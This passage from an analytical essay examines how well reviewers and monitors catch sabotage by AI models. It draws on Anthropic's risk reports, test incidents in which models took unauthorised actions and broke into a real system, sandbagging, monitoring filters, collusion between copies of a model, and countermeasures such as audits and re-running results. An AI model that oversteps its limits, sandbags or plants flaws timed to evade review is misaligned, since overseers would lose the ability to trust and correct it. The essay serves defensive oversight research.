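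These incidents were not sabotage, because the models were carrying out their assigned task and their instructions gave them wrong information about where they were. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In a separate case, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access for a test.

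The incidents are still useful as evidence about whether people notice such incidents. Anthropic found the first three by searching the records of about 141,000 test runs, which Mowshowitz says it did in response to events at OpenAI. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, far rarer than the targets in any of the screening experiments. The search also missed a set of records that Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. Those records contained the fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

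An AI model broke into a real system, and its developer did not find out for about seven months, although the records were available. METR was confident that the risk from Opus 4.6 was low partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The January break-in happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote, but it shows that the absence of known incidents can be weak evidence of low risk when nobody has looked for them.

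A person reading one of these records at the time might have missed the problem too. Anyone who believed the test was a sealed simulation would have seen a model doing the exercise as set. The test setup provided an innocent explanation for the model's behavior, just as ordinary hardware failures provided one at ByteDance.

The office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether it could confirm that there were only three incidents. After finding a fourth, the company searched much more widely. It scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

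That search supports part of Anthropic's claim that catching one instance would lead it to the rest. No employer could search a human saboteur's past work on anything like that scale. But internet access is unusually easy to search for, because it leaves web addresses in the record. A flawed analysis leaves no comparable mark, so the searchers would have to judge whether each analysis was right. They would also need a reviewer other than the suspected model, or at least one they had good reason to trust.

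### The claim that models lack covert skills

The August assessment consists of eight claims, and most of the others depend on the first, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic uses this term to mean the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Anthropic's evidence is that models do poorly in tests of reasoning and acting without giving themselves away.

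If the claim is true, Anthropic can treat the absence of visible misbehaviour as a good sign. How good a sign depends on how likely the company is to notice misbehaviour. Suppose that, before anyone looks, there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious hidden misalignment, and call the chance that Anthropic would notice it d. If Anthropic looks and finds nothing, the chance becomes

0.05 × (1 − d) / (0.05 × (1 − d) + 0.95).

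It falls to about 0.5% if d is 90%, but only to about 3.6% if d is 30%, which is hardly reassuring. Mowshowitz makes the same point by asking whether Anthropic is sure it would notice, given that it ran those 141,000 tests without noticing that they had internet access.

Mowshowitz's summary of the monitoring gives some idea of d. Automated monitors pick out suspicious records, a second stage filters them, and researchers read about 50 of the results each week. The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, which makes the reading manageable, but in two cases it also threw out most of the real problems. Mowshowitz thinks the detection rates are still high enough to reveal a model that misbehaves regularly, and worries more that the misses might follow a pattern.

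The claim about covert skills also doesn't account for how carefully people review the model's work. Anthropic's 2024 experiment with business decisions suggested that a model needs much less skill to get an error past someone who isn't checking than to get past an alert monitor. A model with weak covert skills can therefore still succeed at sabotage if its reviewer defers to it, and tests of the model alone won't measure that deference.

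### Sandbagging in the August report

Anthropic's argument about most kinds of reversible harm inside the company has four steps. A misaligned model would probably try several times, many of the attempts would happen where monitors could see them, the monitors would probably detect at least one, and the company would then probably prevent the harm. If each step were 90% likely given the ones before it, all four would hold about 66% of the time.

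Anthropic explicitly leaves widespread sandbagging out of this argument and separately claims that it would probably prevent any catastrophic harm from it. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's reasons are that sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that the company might catch it. The same source notes Anthropic's caveat that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect.

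Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic would probably catch conscious sandbagging in time, but does not extend this to poor work that comes from something more like a lack of motivation, which Mowshowitz thinks clearly exists to some degree already. A model that tried less hard on safety research than on other work would slow that research even without intending to, and monitors that look for signs of intent would then find none. Mowshowitz doubts that the effect is currently large enough to be a serious problem, but considers Anthropic's argument overconfident.

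That possibility doesn't fit neatly into Anthropic's categories. Its threat model excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, and Mowshowitz objects that the recent serious failures at OpenAI mostly involved harm incidental to the models' goals. Because of the exclusion, the headline rating covers less than a reader might suppose.

### Criticism of the list and the conclusions

Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic publishes these reports, and credits it for disclosing embarrassing facts it could have withheld. But reading the arguments left him less confident that the risk is low, because he had expected better ones. His most general objection is that Anthropic came up with the eight routes itself, so its explanation of how it dealt with each is weak evidence about any it missed. The list would be better evidence if someone else had drawn it up after Anthropic had designed its defences.

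This seems right, though it applies to any safety assessment, and a company has to start with the dangers it can name. It also matters less for deference, because spoiled research and slanted advice are already on the list. The doubt is whether anyone would notice them.

Anthropic anticipated some of the criticism. It listed as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow. It also published Claude's review of the assessment, which raised the concern that a company that knows how it will measure alignment may end up training its models to do well on the measurement. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes such points without changing its conclusions.

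### What METR was able to check

METR has reviewed two parts of the August report. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the part on misalignment. METR describes this review as relatively lightweight. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could check whether the argument held together but not whether the monitoring worked as described. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes METR as questioning the report's methodology.

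A reviewer who has only the company's account of its own evidence must either accept the facts in that account or say that they can't be verified, so the reviewer is also open to a kind of deference.

METR had much better access for its November review of the part on automated research, including extensive data that Anthropic has not made public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, the point at which automated research doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had judged that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If the models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's staff had more AI-driven research to keep up with than the company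 realised, and the frequent human review that its February estimate relied on would be harder to sustain.

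## Detection rates compared and the damage they allow

In the cases so far, the share of errors that reviewers caught ranged from about an eighth to nearly all.

| Reviewers | What was wrong | Told to look for it? | Share caught | How well it transfers to AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students sure of an answer | An AI adviser argued for a wrong one | No | 58% kept their answer | Poorly: they had nothing to search |
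| Greek teachers | A proposed mark was 3 points out | Asked to set the right mark | They removed 36% to 54% of the error | Poorly: the evidence was on the screen |
| Doctors in Pakistan | An AI model recommended wrong diagnoses | No, but trained to check AI output | 54% to 62% of diagnoses right (estimated) | Moderately: experts, but short cases |
| Programmers | Two security flaws in new code | No | 12% | Fairly well |
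| Programmers | The same two flaws | Yes | 54% | Fairly well, if the company can name the danger |
| Testers using a coding agent | A clearly dangerous command | No | 14% | Well for quick approvals only |
| Medical journal reviewers | Eight to ten serious errors in a paper | Asked for an ordinary review | 25% to 34% | Fairly well, for flaws visible in the text |
| Radiologists, normal workload | Cancers in mammograms | Yes | 70% | Only as evidence about rarity |
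| The same radiologists, cancers common | The same cancers | Yes | 88% | Only as evidence about rarity |
| Airport screeners | Fictional weapons in images of bags | Yes | 88% | Poorly: they knew what weapons look like |
| A human auditor with an automated one | AI models trained to sabotage | Yes | 3 of 3 | Moderately: the models had no training in hiding |

Averaging these percentages would make no sense because they measure different things. A doctor in Pakistan could give the right diagnosis without noticing that the model's was wrong. The testers faced one command and a yes-or-no choice, while a journal reviewer had to find several errors in a long paper. The radiologists' figures are from *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

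Some cases have no available detection rate. Anthropic did not publish one for its experiment with business decisions, nobody knows how many flawed changes the Linux maintainers reject in their ordinary work, and surveys of insider fraud cover only the people who were caught.

The programmers and journal reviewers are the best guide to sabotage of technical work, since they had to search long material for flaws that nobody had pointed out. They caught between 12% and 54% of them. A detection rate of 30% is a reasonable middle value for calculations, but a saboteur that chose its errors well could be caught much less often.

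### Why the rates differ

To catch a flaw, a reviewer has to look at the faulty step and recognise what is wrong with it. Instructions mainly affect where reviewers look. In the study by Braz and colleagues, only one uninstructed reviewer noticed the password leak. That reviewer worked at a bank that emailed its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs, which in effect gave the same instruction.

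More time helps reviewers look in more places, but time alone doesn't help much. In the password experiment, reviewers who spent longer were more likely to find the leak, and interrupted reviewers were less likely to. But OpenAI's contractors missed many planted bugs despite spending about 50 minutes on each short program, and *BMJ* reviewers missed most of the serious errors in papers they spent nearly two hours reviewing.

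The expertise that helps people recognise a fault once they see it is knowledge of that particular fault. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment* found that neither education nor experience predicted how well the 30 hired developers reviewed code, although some did far better than others. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that over 60% of *BMJ* reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted its biased way of assigning patients, compared with less than 40% of those who did not reject it. That was the error reviewers found most often, so an approval is weak evidence that a paper has no serious errors.

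Rarity makes people stop looking sooner and demand more evidence. For the radiologists, it multiplied misses by 2.5 with the images unchanged.

Perhaps the most important difference is whether anyone can test the work. Someone who reads an analysis with swapped groups may have almost no chance of catching the flaw, while someone who reanalyses the data from scratch has a very good chance. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment* compared nine versions of the same web application and found that reading the code and attacking the running program were complementary ways of finding security flaws. No experiment in the table compares reading with testing for the same planted errors, so the size of testing's advantage is unknown.

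### How many acts get through

Suppose a misaligned model keeps sabotaging its work until somebody realises what it is doing. Let d be the detection rate and r the attribution rate. Each act either goes undetected, is detected but not recognised as sabotage, or is detected and recognised as sabotage.

| Outcome | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the flaw | 1 − d | It does harm, and the model continues |
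| A reviewer fixes it as an honest mistake | d(1 − r) | It does no harm, and the model continues |
| A reviewer recognises sabotage | dr | The company withdraws the model |

Let S be the expected number of acts that get through before the company withdraws the model. After either of the first two outcomes, the model is back where it started and can expect S further successes. An unnoticed flaw also adds one success. So

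S = (1 − d)(1 + S) + d(1 − r)S

Collecting the terms in S gives S × dr = 1 − d, and therefore

S = (1 − d) / (dr)

With a detection rate of 30%, about 2.3 acts get through if reviewers recognise every flaw they catch as deliberate. If they recognise one in ten as deliberate, about 23 get through. The table varies both inputs, and all the input values are illustrative.

| Detection rate | Every catch recognised | One in four | One in ten | One in a hundred |
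|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.7 | 23 | 57 | 567 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 9.3 | 23 | 233 |
| 60% | 0.7 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 67 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 11 |

Doubling the detection rate from 30% to 60% cuts the number of acts that get through by a factor of 3.5, because reviewers stop more acts directly and also expose the model sooner. Doubling the attribution rate only halves the number, but attribution probably has much more room to improve. The Linux maintainers rejected the few deliberately flawed changes that researchers sent them as an experiment, but took at least some of them for honest mistakes. The attribution rate is the most important input to the estimate and also the least certain, because nobody has measured it for an AI agent's work.

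The number of acts also varies widely around the average. With rates of 30% and one in ten, half of such models would get 16 or fewer acts through before anyone exposed them, and about one in eight would get 50 or more through.

### Many small losses or one decisive error

The total damage is the number of acts times the average harm of each. If each unnoticed flaw wastes 40 hours of other people's work, 23 of them waste just over 900 hours, or roughly half a working year for one person. A team of 50 would lose about 1% of its year. That would be annoying but survivable, and the company would end up knowing that its model was misaligned.

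A model that attempts only a few acts is a different problem. If it makes at most N attempts, the expected number that get through is

(1 − d) × (1 − (1 − dr)ᴺ) / (dr)

The table keeps the detection rate at 30%.

| Attempts | Every catch recognised | One in ten recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 10.6 |
| No limit | 2.3 | 23.3 |

Recognising a flaw as sabotage can only prevent later attempts, so it doesn't help against a single one. One attempt to reverse the safety result on which a company bases a major decision has a 70% chance of success, however good reviewers are at judging intent. Reviewers would need to catch 95% of such flaws to cut that chance to 5%, and the programmers and journal reviewers caught far fewer. The claim that a few catches would suffice is therefore much stronger for a long campaign than for one decisive error.

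The formula also assumes that a reviewer finishes with each act before the model attempts the next. If a hundred copies of a model each plant a flaw on the same morning, about 70 flaws will get through regardless of the attribution rate. Exposing one copy would still help because the company could recheck the other copies' work, but it may already have acted on some of that work.

### When reviewers share blind spots

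An average detection rate is enough for the formula if the model picks the kind of flaw at random each time, but it gives a badly wrong result if the model keeps using the same kind. Suppose again that reviewers catch 55% of easy flaws and 5% of hard ones, and recognise one catch in ten as deliberate. About 8 acts get through if the model always uses easy flaws, and 190 if it always uses hard ones. If the model is equally likely to stick to either kind, the expected number is 99, although the average detection rate is still 30%.

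Adding reviewers only partly solves this, because people tend to make the same mistakes. The best-known test of that tendency, from 1986, used programs rather than reviewers. Engineers had proposed writing several versions of a critical program separately and choosing the output by vote, assuming the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide whether radar data showed a threatening missile. They then ran every program on a million random tests.

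Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true mathematically but not with a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the instructions after another institute's experiment exposed ambiguities in them, and they did not think the instructions caused the shared faults. Some of the same faults appeared at both universities, so common teaching doesn't explain them either. The cause may be that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual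 mistakes and leaves the common ones.

Voting would still have cut the failure rate by a factor of 19. By the experiment's published counts, a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed on about 37 tests in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. But if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one test in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

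Some supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described their work inaccurately. A company also can't easily show that its own checks are independent. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the extreme reliability that aircraft need. Even to be fairly confident that two reviewers together miss less than 1% of flaws, a company would have to plant about 300 flaws and see the pair catch every one. At 50 minutes per flaw, that would take each reviewer 250 hours.

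### Correlated errors among AI models

AI models also seem to share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies, which suggests that better models may be worse at catching one another's mistakes.

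The same study shows that a model judging another model's work marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. In the experiments, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a lone dissenting answer may be worth checking, but 15 models of uneven quality would produce a great many of them.

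*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google. By the usual formula for averaging, n forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The three models are therefore worth about 1.2. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, and at 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1. The comparison is loose, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, however independently they reasoned. Part of the 0.77 may be shared bad luck.

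All these studies measured unintentional errors. Two copies of a misaligned model could share a goal as well as a blind spot, so the second copy might recognise a flaw the first had planted and approve it anyway. This is a good reason to use a reviewing model from another developer, even though models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes.

### Seven measures compared

A company can try to raise the detection rate, raise the attribution rate or limit the harm from each act. The table ranks seven measures roughly by value for money. The ranking is a judgement, since no experiment has compared them all.

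| Measure | Detection | Attribution | Harm per act | Main cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed review | Large gain for the named danger | Little change | No change | A sentence of instruction | Probably more |
| Keeping changes reversible | No change | No change | Large cut, if someone finds the flaw | Delay, and old versions to maintain | None |
| Independently re-running important results | Large gain | Small gain | No change | A second analysis or experiment | Many harmless discrepancies |
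| Random deep audits | Large gain on the few items audited | Possibly a large gain | No change | Days of expert time | Probably few |
| Planted tests | Some gain, and a measured rate | Little change | No change | Time spent reviewing fake work | More |
| A second independent reviewer | Some gain | Little change | No change | Twice the review time | More, if either can object |
| Machine-checked proofs | Near-complete where they apply | No change | No change | A precise specification and a proof | Almost none for reviewers |

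### Directed review and second reviewers

Directed review comes first because it takes so little time. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 analyses are flawed. If an instruction raises the detection rate from 30% to 60% but also raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 10%, reviewers catch six more flaws and raise 49 more mistaken objections. If each mistaken objection takes two hours to settle, catching each extra flaw takes about 16 hours, which is worthwhile because it avoids 40 hours of wasted work.

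A second reviewer who spends an hour on each analysis adds 1,000 hours of work. If the two reviewers are independent, they catch 51% of the flaws, or about four more than one reviewer would. Each extra flaw takes nearly 240 hours to find, not counting time spent on any extra false alarms. Shared blind spots would raise that figure. A second reviewer is therefore most worth using on work where an error would be very damaging, and should preferably have different knowledge from the first or use a different method.

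The instruction has to say what to look for. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of training for peer reviewers. It concluded that emails reminding reviewers to check the items on reporting checklists probably had little or no effect on the completeness of the papers' reporting. It also found that training may slightly improve the detection of errors.

Pointing to specific doubtful items seems to work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. They diagnosed six patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of the patients. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average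 of judgements by three AI models from different families.

Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial in Pakistan, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points, so the cues may have recovered roughly half the loss, though the two trials used different models and doctors. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the traffic lights. The result is still encouraging because it suggests AI models with correlated errors can help people notice bad advice.

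### Planted tests

Planted tests are the only measure on the list from which a company can learn its own detection rate. They also make people search longer. In the first experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that a display held no target when researchers had added many test displays, compared with 13.5 seconds when a second person was checking the same displays.

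In the second experiment, the tests raised both correct detections and false alarms, so people seem to have become more willing to report a target without getting better at distinguishing targets from other items. The same paper notes that the benefit of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen searches, so a company would have to keep testing. The tests also have to resemble the danger, because in earlier work the paper describes, a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

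For a company worried about one decisive error, these tests are more useful for measuring how well its reviewers detect flaws than for preventing the error. Even if the tests raised the detection rate from 30% to 45%, reviewers would still miss the error more than half the time. But a company that learns its reviewers catch only 30% of planted flaws has a strong reason not to rely on them for its most important decisions.

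### Re-running results

A second analysis of the same data avoids the weaknesses of reading, because someone only has to notice that two answers differ, not spot the faulty step. Cost has usually been the obstacle. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that N independent versions of a program cost about N times as much as one, but that language models have made programs so cheap that people are experimenting with many versions again.

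A company could give its written plan and raw data to an agent from a different developer and compare the results. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests a limit to this check, because if half of the faults in AI-written analyses also turned up in other agents' versions, two agents would sometimes agree on a wrong answer. The check could also miss a deliberate flaw that resembles a common mistake, since the second agent might make the same mistake by accident.

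Honest versions will often differ in trivial ways as well. In the experiment that preceded Knight and Leveson's, programs that did the same sums in a different order gave slightly different answers, which made correct programs look faulty. To prevent this, Knight and Leveson gave every student the same function for comparing numbers. A company can similarly decide beforehand how large a difference it will investigate.

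A company should also decide what happens while people investigate a disagreement between two analyses. Engineers have faced this question in systems that must act before anyone can investigate. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control parts of its wings, and a lasting disagreement between them disconnected the system so that the crew could use backup procedures. Railway engineers around Gothenburg made signals turn red when two programs disagreed. A false alarm there stops a train, which is much better than a collision. A company makes a similar choice when it keeps its old safety filter running until two analyses agree.

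### Random deep audits

In a deep audit, experts thoroughly review a finished piece of work, with access to the data and the agent's logs, and enough time to redo parts of the work. Choosing the work at random after the agent has finished prevents the agent from knowing which pieces will be audited.

Suppose the company audits one analysis in 20. An audit takes 20 hours and catches 90% of flaws of any kind, and the auditors recognise half of the flaws they catch as deliberate. Ordinary review takes one hour, and reviewers recognise one in ten of the flaws they catch as deliberate. The audits then take as much time as giving every analysis a second reviewer. The table shows how many acts of sabotage would get through before exposure.

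| Review process | Average flaws (30% caught in ordinary review) | Hard flaws (5% caught) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 23 | 190 |
| Two independent reviewers | 10 | 93 |
| One reviewer, with one in 20 audited | 13 | 33 |

Two reviewers do slightly better than the audits against average flaws but far worse against hard ones. Nearly all of the audits' advantage on hard flaws depends on the auditors' skill at judging intent. If they too recognised only one flaw in ten as deliberate, the audit figures would rise to 20 and 98, and a second reviewer would be the better choice in both columns.

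Auditors can judge intent better than ordinary reviewers because they can give the agent the same assignment many times. If it makes the same harmful error in 30 of 50 runs, but in only one of 50 runs of a version where the error would do no harm, clumsiness is a poor explanation. The agent might still be reacting oddly to the wording without intending harm, so auditors should try other wordings before they accuse the model of sabotage.

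Random audits protect poorly against a single decisive error. Auditing one analysis in 20 lowers the chance of missing the error from 70% to 67%, so auditors need to examine the few results behind major decisions every time.

### Machine-checked proofs

For some kinds of work, a computer can check the reasoning completely. The author writes a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker tests every step against the rules of logic. If the checker accepts the proof, it makes no difference whether an honest expert or a misaligned model wrote it. Reviewers only have to trust the checker, which can be quite small, and read the statement being proved.

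Reading the statement still takes work. A proof that a program correctly subtracts group A's results from group B's doesn't help if the data file has the groups swapped. A proof also cannot show that a set of test questions resembles what real users ask. Proofs suit mathematics, encryption and access-control code, where people can state exactly what they want. Most experimental research offers no such statement to prove, so proofs are at the bottom of the list even though they give the strongest guarantee on it.

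The main drawback of machine-checked proofs is the work of writing the specification and the proof. AI models can now do much of the proof writing, and the checker would reject any faulty proof they wrote. It would also reject an incomplete proof of a true claim, but fixing that falls to the author rather than the reviewer.

### Keeping changes reversible

The other measures either block flaws or expose the model that introduced them. Reversibility limits the damage from flaws that reviewers miss, so it is valuable even if the detection rate is much lower than people think.

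Suppose the faulty safety filter causes 1,000 extra dangerous answers a day when everyone uses it, and someone discovers the fault after 60 days, for a total of 60,000. If the company gives the filter to only 1% of users for the first 30 days, and the fault is still discovered on day 60, the total falls to about 30,000. If the company also compares those users' conversations with everyone else's and finds the fault by the end of the trial, the total is about 300.

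The XZ backdoor shows the value of delay, because the main stable versions of Linux had not yet included the compromised release when Freund published his warning.

To reverse a change in research, a company has to restore the old file and also know which later experiments, decisions and models relied on the result. It therefore needs to record those links from the beginning. This is tedious, but without the record, someone who finds a false result may not know what else to correct.

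Waiting 30 days before fully adopting each change also delays the good ones. If the new filter had worked, most users would have gone a month without it. It makes sense to wait longest where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

Some harm cannot be undone. A company can't recall dangerous information once it is public, or restore the health of someone who followed bad medical advice. It can retrain a model built on a false result, but not after losing control of it. When a decision could cause harm of this kind, the independent analysis has to come first, and the company has to be willing to postpone the decision if the two answers differ.
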